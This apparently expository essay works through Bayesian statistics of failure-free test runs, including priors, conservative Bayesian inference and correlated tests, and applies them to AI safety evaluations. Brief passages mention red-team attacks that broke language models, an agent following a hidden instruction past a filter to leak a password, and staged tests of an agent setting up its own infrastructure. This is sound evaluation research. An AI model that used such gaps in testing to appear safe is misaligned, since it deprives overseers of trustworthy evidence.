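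The ceiling still holds, though, because its proof requires a clean run to have a probability between (1 − θ)ⁿ and 1 at each failure rate θ, and the kind of correlation found among paraphrased prompts only makes clean runs more likely. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how a cautious assessor should allow for doubts about independence. In the worst case, dependence between tests makes a clean run likely if the system misses its target and unlikely if it meets it.

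### The posterior near zero

Many priors lead to nearly the same posterior after a long run of tests without a failure. If the prior density is continuous and positive at θ = 0, the posterior distribution of nθ approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1 as n grows, so the posterior probability that θ ≤ x/n approaches 1 − e⁻ˣ for any fixed x ≥ 0.

To prove this, we express the failure rate in units of 1/n as x = nθ. The posterior density of x is proportional to (1 − x/n)ⁿ π(x/n). As n grows, (1 − x/n)ⁿ tends to e⁻ˣ and π(x/n) tends to π(0). Since π(0) doesn't depend on x, it cancels when the density is normalized, so the posterior density of x tends to e⁻ˣ.

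We also have to check that no probability is lost to higher rates in the limit. Let δ be a small rate below which π stays close to π(0). Before rescaling, the area above δ is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially, while the area near zero shrinks only like 1/n. Below δ, (1 − x/n)ⁿ never exceeds e⁻ˣ, so the total area there converges as well. The proof uses the density only near zero, so elsewhere the density may jump or even be zero.

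Setting x = 3 gives the 3/n bound again, this time as a 95% probability that θ is below 3/n. For tolerances ε well below 1/n, the confidence is close to nε, so it is about 1% when ε is a hundredth of 1/n and about 0.1% when ε is a thousandth of 1/n.

Bochkina and Green (2014), in *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models*, prove a general theorem that includes this limit. Under the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem, when the true value is in the interior of the possible range, the posterior approaches a bell curve whose width shrinks like 1/√n. Bochkina and Green study true values on the edge of the range, such as a failure rate of exactly zero, and find that the width shrinks like 1/n instead. This happens because a bell curve arises around a peak where the log-likelihood levels off, but the log-likelihood of a clean run, n ln(1 − θ), has slope −n at θ = 0. Their theorem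 assumes that the true rate is zero, so every run is clean. But the posterior depends only on the record, so the same limit describes a long clean run from a system that sometimes fails.

The condition at θ = 0 matters. For the prior with density 2θ, which is zero there, Bochkina and Green's limit is a Gamma distribution. The 95% bound moves from 3.0/n to 4.7/n, a modest change. But after 10,000 clean tests, the confidence that θ ≤ 10⁻⁶ drops from 1% to 0.005%. (A density that rises without limit towards zero has the opposite effect.)

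Fudenberg and colleagues give a more extreme example, a prior density proportional to e^(−1/θ), where θ is the failure rate. This density is positive at every rate above zero but falls extremely fast as θ approaches zero. After 10,000 clean tests, the posterior is concentrated around a failure rate of 1%, even though a system with that rate would pass all 10,000 tests with a probability of only about e⁻¹⁰⁰. This happens because the assessor's prior made much lower rates even less plausible than that. Moving the posterior down to around 1 in 10,000 would take about 100 million clean tests. As Fudenberg and colleagues explain, the number of tests needed under this prior grows with the square of 1/θ.

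This is consistent with the proof that long enough runs always succeed. For this prior, the probability q of rates below ε/2 has a logarithm of about −2/ε. The required number of tests grows like (1/ε) × ln(1/q), so here it grows like 1/ε².

### Full support alone fixes no number

With the flat prior, the clean run of 10,000 tests gave 95% confidence that θ is within the tolerance of 3 in 10,000. A second assessor puts 99% of the prior evenly on rates between 3 and 6 in 10,000 and spreads the other 1% evenly from 0 to 1, so this prior also rules out no failure rate. After the same run, the second assessor is 0.006% confident that θ is at most 3 in 10,000.

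The trick works for any number of tests and any tolerance below one half. Put a share 1 − η of the prior evenly between ε and 2ε, and spread the remaining η evenly from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, the area below ε is at most ηε. Rates between ε and 2ε pass all n tests with probability at least (1 − 2ε)ⁿ, so Zₙ is at least (1 − η)(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. This gives

P(θ ≤ ε after a clean run) ≤ ηε / [(1 − η)(1 − 2ε)ⁿ]

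With n and ε fixed, a small enough η makes the right-hand side arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the jumps at ε and 2ε with steep slopes makes the density continuous, so requiring positive density everywhere doesn't help. Conversely, a prior with nearly all its probability just below ε has full support and gives nearly 100% confidence in θ ≤ ε before any testing.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that the probability of θ > ε falls to zero for every full-support prior, because that proof fixes the prior before letting the number of clean tests grow. Under the second assessor's prior, for example, about 52,000 clean tests are enough for 95% confidence that θ is at most 3 in 10,000. But for any n that a regulator writes into a rule, there is some full-support prior under which n clean tests barely lower the probability that θ > ε.

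The two Boeing 737 Max crashes prompted Singpurwalla and Lai to ask when an unbroken record of successes can certify a product. They likewise conclude that the answer depends on "what one starts with".

### "Not excluded", "improbable" and "bounded for every prior"

After 10,000 clean tests, a failure rate above 3 in 10,000 still has positive probability under every full-support prior. This is a weak statement, because the probability could be as small as 10⁻⁵⁰. Its size depends on the prior, and is 5% for the assessor with the flat prior but 99.994% for the one whose prior has the lump between 3 and 6 in 10,000. Anyone who wants a bound that both assessors must accept has to restrict the priors further, because full support alone doesn't provide one.

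A simple restriction is to limit how much the density may vary. Suppose its highest value is at most R times its lowest. Compared with the flat prior, the area below ε can then gain or lose relative to the area above it by a factor of at most R, so the posterior odds on θ ≤ ε are within a factor of R of the flat prior's odds. Priors with a step at ε come as close to these limits as anyone likes. For 10,000 clean tests, the ranges are:

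| Highest density divided by lowest | Confidence that θ ≤ 3 in 10,000 | Confidence that θ ≤ 1 in 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the flat prior) | 95% | 1.0% |
| Up to 10 | 66% to 99.5% | 0.1% to 9.1% |
| Up to 100 | 16% to 99.9% | 0.01% to 50% |
| No limit | Anything between 0% and 100% | Anything between 0% and 100% |

Another restriction is a minimum probability that each prior must give to certain sets of rates. Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, prove that if a group of Bayesians all give at least some shared minimum probability to every reasonable set of parameter values, their posteriors all concentrate near the observed frequencies at a rate that holds for the whole group. In a clean run, the observed frequency of failure is zero. The inequality for long runs gives a simple example of this. If everyone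 agrees that q is at least one in a million, the 336,000 clean tests calculated above for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 are enough for all of them.

Zhao and colleagues constrain the prior with a single statement that an engineer might be able to defend, such as 90% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no worse than a design goal. Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, which fixes only the defensible parts of the prior and reports the worst posterior consistent with them. In their example, the goal is about one fatality in 9 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers, and they want to support the claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

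When a car has had no fatalities, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the human rate. The prior odds are 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes 69 million fatality-free miles. An engineer who began with only 10% confidence in the goal would need 476 million miles.

But no amount of driving would support a claim stricter than the goal. The engineer's statement puts 90% of the probability at or below the goal but doesn't specify where, so all of it could be exactly at the goal. Requiring positive prior density at every failure rate would change little, because the prior could still spread a vanishingly small probability over the rates below the goal.

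The limit on density also shows how strongly a prior must favor low failure rates to support a strict claim. After 10,000 clean tests, a flat prior gives odds of about 1 to 99 that the failure rate is at most one in a million. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the prior density at some rate below one in a million must be at least about 1,900 times the density at some rate above it. The assessor would have to justify that difference with evidence other than the tests.

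## Can a prior that favours very low rates justify the claim?

An assessor can easily write down a prior whose density is steep enough near zero to support a strict claim. The table compares the flat (uniform) prior with three that favour low rates. For each prior, it gives the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million, before and after the same 10,000 clean tests.

| Prior | Confidence that θ ≤ 10⁻⁶ before | After 10,000 clean tests | Odds multiplied by about |
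| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 10,050 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.064% | 11.2% | 199 |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻¹² to 1 | 50% | 77.4% | 3.4 |
| Half at exactly zero, half uniform | 50% | 99.99% | 10,100 |

The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which rises without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. It is a common default, and Zhao and colleagues note that regulatory guidance suggests it. The prior probability that θ ≤ ε is about (2/π)√ε when ε is small. After n clean tests, that probability is about 1.13 × √(nε), as long as nε is also small. Here nε is 0.01, so the confidence is about 11%. Under the flat prior, the confidence is close to nε, or 1%, so two priors that people recommend as neutral give confidences that differ elevenfold on the same record.

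The log-uniform prior gives the same probability to every factor of ten. Six of the twelve factors of ten between 10⁻¹² and 1 lie below 10⁻⁶, which gives the 50%. To get the posterior, we compare areas under (1 − θ)ⁿ/θ. The total area is ln(10¹²) minus the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000, which is 27.63 − 9.79 = 17.84. The area below 10⁻⁶ is 13.81, and 13.81/17.84 is 77.4%. Roughly, the tests rule out the four factors of ten above 1 in 10,000 and leave eight, six of them below one in a million.

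Under the last prior, the probability that θ is exactly zero after n clean tests is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 10,001/10,002 for n = 10,000. Rates between zero and 10⁻⁶ add almost no further probability.

Only the uniform prior has positive density everywhere in the sense the main result requires. The Jeffreys density is infinite at zero, the log-uniform prior gives zero probability to every rate below 10⁻¹², and the last prior has a point mass.

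### How much of the confidence comes from the tests

The last column of the table shows how much a clean run of 10,000 tests multiplies the prior odds that the failure rate is one in a million or less. This multiplier is the average chance of a clean run among rates of one in a million or less, divided by the average chance among higher rates. The first average is above 99% under all four priors, because a system with such a low failure rate nearly always passes all 10,000 tests. The multiplier therefore depends almost entirely on how high the assessor expected the failure rate to be if it was above one in a million.

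The tests multiply the odds by roughly 10,000 under both the first and last priors. One assessor ends at 1% and the other at 99.99% because one started at a million to one against and the other at even odds. Under the log-uniform prior, a system that misses the tolerance still has a 29% chance of passing every test, since its failure rate may well be about 1 in 100,000. The clean run is therefore weak evidence, and most of the final 77% comes from the prior.

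The 50% in the log-uniform row comes from choosing 10⁻¹² as the lowest rate. If the assessor stops at 10⁻⁸ instead, testing raises the confidence from 25% to 53%. If the assessor goes down to 10⁻²⁰, testing raises it from 70% to 89%. No feasible amount of testing could show which cutoff is right. Removing the cutoff doesn't help, because the area under 1/θ near zero is infinite, so the prior is no longer a probability distribution.

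The point mass gives the most impressive result in the table, but it deserves the most suspicion. After only 98 clean tests, that assessor is 99% sure that the system will never fail. This happens because the assessor is comparing a flawless system with one whose failure rate was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Half of such flawed systems fail more than half the time, and a few clean tests are enough to rule those out. If the assessor instead spreads the flawed half of the prior log-uniformly from 10⁻¹² to 1, the same 10,000 tests raise the probability of a zero rate from 50% to only 61%. If that half sits just above one in a million, they raise it to 50.25%. A developer who reports the 99.99% is relying on an assumption about flawed systems at least as much as on the belief that this one may be flawless.

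### The case for expecting perfection

Some statisticians and engineers think that a point mass at a failure rate of zero is often the honest choice. Singpurwalla and Lai start from the weakness that the flat prior also shows in the sunrise problem. Under that prior, no failure-free run, however long, makes it probable that a product will never fail. They write that experimental scientists would balk at this after a long string of successes.

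Harold Jeffreys himself proposed a different prior from the one in the table, with a lump of probability k at each end of the range and the rest spread evenly. With k = ¼, the probability that the product never fails, however many times it is used, becomes (n + 1)/(n + 3). The statistician José Bernardo later put all the lumped probability at the end where the product never fails, which gives the (n + 1)/(n + 2) of the fourth row. Singpurwalla and Lai also describe a prior of this general kind for software that its makers have vetted and largely cleared of flaws.

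Their appeal to scientific intuition is weak, because they recommend a prior on the grounds that it gives the answer people wanted. Vetting is a better reason, since it provides evidence about this product that the tests don't. They are also wrong to suggest that a steep density without a lump of probability at zero can do the same job once n is large. For one of their examples, the chance that N further uses all succeed is about (n/(n + N))^0.1, which falls slowly but still goes to zero as N grows, however large n is.

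Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a more concrete argument. If a program contains no fault that could cause the failure, its failure rate is exactly zero. Careful design and proofs of correctness are evidence about whether there are faults, so it makes sense to express that evidence as a "probability of perfection". Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply this to a nuclear reactor's protection system, which may be simple enough to have no faults. In their example, the assessor is 70% confident before testing that the system has none.

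The argument applies poorly to systems that learn from data. Salako and Zhao say that the software of a self-driving car can't be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. Even perfect software wouldn't bring the car's fatality rate to zero, since a tyre can burst on a motorway.

In the earlier challenge by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, attackers broke all 22 language models. If each model had independently had a 50% chance of being unbreakable, attackers would break all 22 in only about one in four million such challenges. This result doesn't rule out a zero rate for every kind of failure, but putting half the prior at zero for a general-purpose model needs justification.

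### Who gets to choose the prior?

Suppose a developer shows a regulator the fourth row of the table. The arithmetic is correct, and the developer may sincerely hold the prior. But the developer could have picked any of the four priors, and the conclusion ranges from 1% to 99.99% depending on that choice. The developer also has a commercial interest in the answer.

Requiring the developer to fix the prior before testing helps a little, because the developer then can't try several priors on the results and keep the most favourable. But a developer who expects a clean run, as many now reasonably do, can still choose a prior under which a clean run will be enough to justify the claim.

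The regulator can just as easily choose a prior that favours rates above the tolerance, like the earlier one that put 99% of the probability just above it. The developer can then fairly complain that the regulator has decided the case in advance. A developer may know more about the system than the regulator does, but should then be able to explain what it knows, so that the regulator can judge that evidence instead of relying on the developer's confidence.

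Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the longer journal version of the self-driving-car study, that the problem is having to specify a complete prior. An engineer may have good grounds for one or two statements about a failure rate, but using Bayes' rule in the usual way requires a full probability distribution. Engineers often choose one for mathematical convenience, which adds assumptions that nobody has justified. Those assumptions would hardly matter if the data contained plenty of failures, but the conclusion can depend heavily on them when there are few or none.

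### Conservative Bayesian inference, step by step

In conservative Bayesian inference, the developer has to defend one statement about the prior, and an imaginary sceptic fills in the rest.

1. The developer states a confidence c that θ is at most some goal a, and gives the evidence for it. The claim to be tested is that θ is at most b, where b is larger than a.
2. The sceptic may use any prior that agrees with the statement, and looks for the one that gives the lowest confidence in θ ≤ b after n clean tests.
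3. The sceptic has to put probability c somewhere between 0 and a. Of all the systems in that range, one with a rate of exactly a is the least likely to pass every test, so all of c goes there.
4. The remaining 1 − c has to go above a. Between a and b it would support the claim, so the sceptic puts it above b, and as close to b as possible, because those systems have the best chance of passing.

Bayes' rule with these two rates gives the worst-case confidence:

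P(θ ≤ b after a clean run) = c(1 − a)ⁿ / [c(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The posterior odds are therefore c/(1 − c) multiplied by [(1 − a)/(1 − b)]ⁿ. (Strictly, the sceptic can only approach this value, since the second lump has to lie just above b.)

If a developer is 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million and wants to claim that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000, then c = 0.9, a = 10⁻⁶ and b = 10⁻⁴. As in the self-driving-car example, the tests have to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.11. Each clean test multiplies the odds by about 1.000099, so the developer needs ln 2.11 / 0.000099, or about 7,550 clean tests. That is about a quarter of the 29,956 needed without a prior.

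The saving depends heavily on c:

| Prior confidence that θ ≤ 10⁻⁶ | Clean tests for 95% confidence that θ ≤ 10⁻⁴ |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 51,934 |
| 50% | 29,741 |
| 80% | 15,739 |
| 90% | 7,548 |
| 95% | None |

A developer who is only 10% confident that the system meets the goal needs more tests than one who uses no prior, because the sceptic decides where the other 90% of the probability goes.

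Suppose the developer wants to claim that the system meets the goal itself, so that b = a. The sceptic puts the remaining probability just above a, where a system passes the tests almost exactly as often as one at a. The fraction (1 − a)/(1 − b) becomes 1, so the worst-case confidence stays at c however many tests the system passes without a failure. For any b below a, the worst-case confidence is zero, as it was for claims stricter than the goal in the self-driving-car example.

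With the 90% prior above, 10,000 clean tests guarantee at least 96.0% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, 90.8% that it is at most 1 in 100,000, and 90%, the same as the prior, that it is at most one in a million. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the one-in-a-million bound could instead defend a stricter prior, such as 90% confidence in one in ten million, but would still need about 830,000 clean tests. Raising confidence in a bound b from 90% to 95% always takes at least about 0.75/b clean tests, so even with a favourable prior, n clean tests can provide that increase only for bounds of roughly 1/n or higher.

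The method is most useful when the required failure rate is modest. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. The design goal is one failure in 10,000 miles, but the claim to be supported is only one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicles meet the goal, the formula shows that they need about 830 failure-free miles to support the claim, compared with nearly 3,000 without a prior.

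The reported confidence is a lower bound, because every prior that agrees with the developer's statement gives at least that much confidence. This holds even if nobody believes the sceptic's prior, which puts all its probability on two rates. But the sceptic picks a new prior for each claim, so the lower bounds for different tolerances don't form one coherent opinion about the system.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

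Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, examine a different claim, that the next m uses will all succeed. Under the flat prior, 4,602 clean tests give a 99% chance that the next 46 uses succeed. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to failure rates up to 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. A sceptic who may distribute those probabilities freely within each range needs 46,861 clean tests for the same 99% chance. So even the flat prior, which seems to assume little, gives an answer that depends largely on its exact shape.

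They also warn that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in an upper bound is not the one that gives the lowest chance of getting through future uses without a failure, so an assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for every claim.

The second extension separates different types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that can intervene without need or fail to intervene when it should. The distinction doesn't affect the number of tests required if there are no failures, but it can make an enormous difference after a single failure. If the developer's statement leaves open that a good monitor never makes that type of error, the sceptic will assume that it never does. The failure then counts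 as proof that the monitor isn't a good one, and no number of later failure-free tests can restore the 95% confidence. The developer can avoid this by showing that even good monitors make each type of error at some small rate.

### When more clean tests make things worse

All of this assumes that the tests are independent, but the method can also include doubt about independence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* uses a model with two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another. The model ranges from fully independent tests to tests in which the first outcome repeats forever. In the latter case, a system with failure rate θ has a 1 − θ chance of passing any number of tests.

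Suppose the developer in the worked example admits a 1% probability that the tests are positively correlated. The sceptic takes this 1% from the 10% that lies outside the goal and assigns it to a system with a rate just above 1 in 10,000 whose outcomes always repeat. After 7,548 clean tests, the worst-case confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 is only slightly lower, at 94.5% instead of 95%. It peaks at 98.8% after about 68,000 clean tests, then falls back to 90% after 2.3 million and to 50% after 4.5 million, and eventually goes to zero.

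This happens because the sceptic's prior gives the good systems a failure rate of exactly one in a million. A system with that rate would be expected to have failed by now, but one whose outcomes always repeat would still be passing. The paper proves that when the prior on the failure rate is a density, any positive probability of positive correlation eventually makes the worst-case confidence collapse. Doubts about negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, have no noticeable effect. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper finds the same rise and fall with a more elaborate model.

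The sceptic's prior is too extreme to justify stopping at 68,000 tests. A developer who could defend putting some probability on rates far below one in a million would delay the collapse. But Salako and Zhao rightly warn that an endless run without failures may mean that the test cases are too easy or that the checker misses failures. More tests of the same kind can't rule that out, so the developer needs evidence about the test cases and the checker.

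A point mass at zero prevents the collapse, because a long run of passes doesn't make a flawless system more likely to fail. Worst-case confidence still has a ceiling, which Salako and Zhao put at c/(c + (1 − b)φ), where c is now the prior probability of no faults and φ is the probability of positive correlation. With c = 70% and φ = 5%, the ceiling is 93%. After a long enough clean run, the only remaining explanations are that the system is flawless or that it repeats its previous results, and in both cases the next test would pass.

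### Is there a right prior for something that has never happened?

A more radical objection is that some failures have no right prior. On this view, a probability is canonical when all reasonable scientific frameworks give nearly the same number from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical because everyone uses the same orbital mechanics and new observations keep correcting the estimate. The chance of an unprecedented catastrophe isn't, if the rival theories all predicted the uneventful past equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is then close to 1, so each camp stays close to its prior.

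Ten thousand tests without a failure shift the odds between a failure rate of one in a million and one in a billion by only about 1%, so two people who disagree about which rate is right will disagree almost exactly as much after seeing the results.

One reply is that there can be evidence without precedents. The inhabitants of a planet that had never been hit could still use physics learned from other observations to work out what a moon-sized object heading for them would do. Similarly, people can learn a great deal about algorithms, institutions and economics without waiting for a disaster. But the inhabitants agree on the physics, while people who argue about AI catastrophes disagree about the mechanism itself. Only observations for which their theories make different predictions can bring their views closer, and sometimes they draw opposite lessons from the same event. If a new model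 finds many security holes, for example, one camp may see a more dangerous attacker and the other a better tool for defence.

I think that's too pessimistic as a general conclusion, though it is right about clean runs.

A likelihood ratio near 1 means that one body of evidence barely distinguishes the theories, but other evidence may distinguish them better. To get such evidence, the two sides can agree before a test on an intermediate event that would have to happen before the disaster, and on which way each result should shift their views.

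This is much easier for the failures that red teams test than for the end of civilisation. Part of the case against canonical probabilities is that nobody can define an event such as the permanent loss of humanity's potential precisely enough to check it. But a program can check whether an agent leaked a password. The developer and the regulator can also use data to argue about each step that leads to a leak, such as reading a hidden instruction, starting to follow it and getting past a filter.

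### What counts as evidence for a prior

Design can supply the strongest evidence, because it may explain why a failure can't happen. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a simple safety subsystem that stops a car without relying on machine learning. Engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional methods even if they can't verify the driving software. The equivalent for an AI agent might be a short piece of ordinary code that blocks any payment a person hasn't approved. The prior then depends on that code and on the assumption that the agent can't get around it.

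Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence in a verified system on the fraction of similar systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use, and then lowering it for doubts about the data. If one verified system in 20 later showed a fault, a proof by itself supports at most about 95% confidence that the next system has none. They add that even an extensive record can't distinguish systems without faults from systems whose faults cause failures extremely rarely. This is a reason to state a target failure rate slightly above zero instead of claiming perfection.

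The record of past systems can also support a prior without any proofs, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants 90% prior confidence that a new model fails at most once in a million uses. If the developer starts with a flat prior on the share of its models that meet this standard, it needs eight earlier models that all met it. Showing this for one model at 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free uses, so the eight models need about 24 million in total. The 1/n limit still applies to the tests of those earlier models. The new model also has to resemble the old ones, and Anthropic's browser test showed how much one developer's models can differ.

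Turning such evidence into a number takes judgement. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper recommends formal methods for questioning experts, like those used in a large assessment of nuclear risks, to make the reasoning open to inspection and less prone to bias. These methods don't identify a single correct value of c, so the assessor should work out the result for each defensible value. In the worked example, an assessor who could defend any value from 80% to 95% would have to report that the claim needs anywhere from 15,739 clean tests to none.

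## What does a clean run say about millions of later uses?

A developer about to release a system may care more about whether it will get through the first million uses without a failure than about its exact failure rate. After a clean run of 10,000 tests, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is still quite plausible, and at that rate a million uses would produce about 100 failures.

For a given failure rate θ, the next N uses all go well with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. The assessor doesn't know θ, so we average this probability over the posterior after n clean tests:

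P(no failure in the next N uses) = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ᴺ (1 − θ)ⁿ π(θ) dθ / Zₙ = Zₘ / Zₙ, where m = n + N

The formula divides the prior probability of the longer clean run by that of the shorter one. Under the flat prior, Zₙ is 1/(n + 1), so the ratio is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

After 10,000 clean tests, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 99% for the next 100 uses, 50% for the next 10,000, 9% for the next 100,000 and about 1% for the next million. These figures assume the later uses come from the same distribution as the tests.

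Many other priors give nearly the same result. If the density is continuous and positive at zero, Zₙ is close to π(0)/n for large n, so the ratio Zₘ/Zₙ is close to n/(n + N). How large n must be depends on the prior. After 10,000 clean tests, the earlier assessor who put 99% of the probability on failure rates between 3 and 6 in 10,000 would put the chance of a million clean uses below one in a million.

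For 95% confidence that a million later uses will pass without a failure, n/(n + N) has to reach 0.95, which takes about 19 million clean tests. Few developers can run that many. This is one reason to release a system in stages, so that early uses without a failure add to n, or to forecast rare failures from the most dangerous outputs seen in testing.

### A hundred failures on average

With N = 1, the formula gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next use fails. The expected number of failures in N uses is therefore N/(n + 2), or about 100 in a million uses after 10,000 clean tests.

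The forecast of a hundred failures is an average over the assessor's posterior, which spreads its probability over rates that differ by factors of a hundred or more. Under the flat prior, the central 90% range for the number of failures runs from about 5 to about 300, and the median is 69. There is a 1% chance of no failures, which comes almost entirely from the possibility that the rate is around one in a million or lower. If the assessor knew that the rate was exactly 1 in 10,000, a hundred would be a good forecast, because the actual number would fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. The chance of no failures would then be about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

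The first results after release would also quickly change the expected number of failures. If one of the first ten uses failed, the assessor would expect about 200 failures in the next million. If the first 100,000 uses were clean, the assessor would expect about nine.

For the four priors compared earlier, the same 10,000 clean tests give very different predictions:

| Prior | Chance of no failure in the next million uses | Expected failures |
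| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1.0% | 100 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 10% | 50 |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻¹² to 1 | 74% | 5.6 |
| Half at exactly zero, half uniform | 99.99% | 0.01 |

In the last two rows, the average describes an outcome that the assessor doesn't expect. Under the log-uniform prior, there will probably be no failures, but if there are any, there will be about 22 on average. The average of 0.01 in the last row combines near certainty of no failures with a 1 in 10,000 chance of about a hundred failures.

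Tests that contain failures support a much firmer estimate, at least for the prompts tested. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports an experiment in which two small models with public weights answered 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk, 100 times each. With the randomness setting (temperature) at zero, Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3% of the time. At those rates, 100,000 such queries would produce about 5,400 harmful answers from Gemma 3N E4B and 1,300 from GPT-OSS-20B. These rates are averages over the prompts, so the real number would depend on which prompts people sent.

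The paper contrasts these results with nearly identical benchmark scores of 0.978 and 0.989, based on three samples per prompt, and concludes that shallow testing hides failures. Its numbers don't fully support this. The labels from the 100-sample runs imply scores of only about 0.88 and 0.92, and taking fewer samples makes a score noisier but doesn't raise it on average, so something else must account for part of the gap. The labels also came from an AI judge, although the author checked 100 of them by hand.

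### The same problem in aircraft software

Software engineers reached the same conclusion about clean runs in the early 1990s. They were worried about computers that control aircraft, for which the most quoted requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

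In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) measured testing in hours instead of separate uses. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate and gave that rate a gamma prior, a distribution with two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is [(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they reduced this to t₀/(t₀ + t), which has the same form as n/(n + N).

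Such an observer gives even odds that the software will run without failing for as long again as it already has. For the median time to the next failure to be a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also give an example of an engineer who wants a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe in the million-hour median before testing starts.

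Finding and fixing faults tends to improve reliability more slowly as testing goes on. Testing usually reveals the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In data from one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so clean tests from before a repair can't simply count towards the run for the repaired version. The same caution applies when a red team patches a model after each successful attack.

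A good development record, diverse designs and mathematical proofs can all add some confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't think combining them would close a gap of several orders of magnitude. One alternative was to require less reliability from the software. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection.

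Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a matching conclusion at NASA's Langley Research Center. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about ten billion hours. They calculated that a tester would wait, on average, about 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is too few for a reliable test, and waiting for three would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

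AI developers can get around part of this by running tests in parallel and often faster than real use. Butler and Finelli allow for this too. By their formula, testers could check a system that receives one input a month in about 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But the ratio of tests to later uses is what matters, and people use popular AI services at least as fast as most testers can run tests.

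### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers had hoped to avoid these impossible tests by combining several programs. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, and the system runs all three versions once a second. Each version fails once in a million executions, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If they don't, Butler and Finelli show that the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

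Testing can't settle whether two versions of a program fail independently when joint failures are rare enough. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

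A similar multiplication appears in tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task that takes several steps, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators can divide the task into milestones and test each one separately, starting the agent from a prepared state. As in other tests for dangerous capabilities, a test is clean when the agent doesn't succeed.

How many later attempts a clean record of this kind can support depends heavily on whether the agent loses its progress when an attempt is unsuccessful. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) considers a task with four milestones and ten clean tests at each. It calculates how many attempts, each being one try at one milestone, the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 in 100, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every unsuccessful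 attempt sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

Both numbers come from the highest milestone probabilities that are still plausible given the record. If the agent has the same chance p of passing each milestone, all 40 tests are clean with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 2.5% gives p = 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

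With a full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row to finish. In B attempts, such a streak can end at any of B − 3 points, so the chance that the agent finishes is at most (B − 3)p⁴. This stays below 1 in 100 up to B = 169. The bound is slightly too high because it ignores the attempts wasted on incomplete streaks. A computer-assisted calculation that includes them raises the limit on B to 185.

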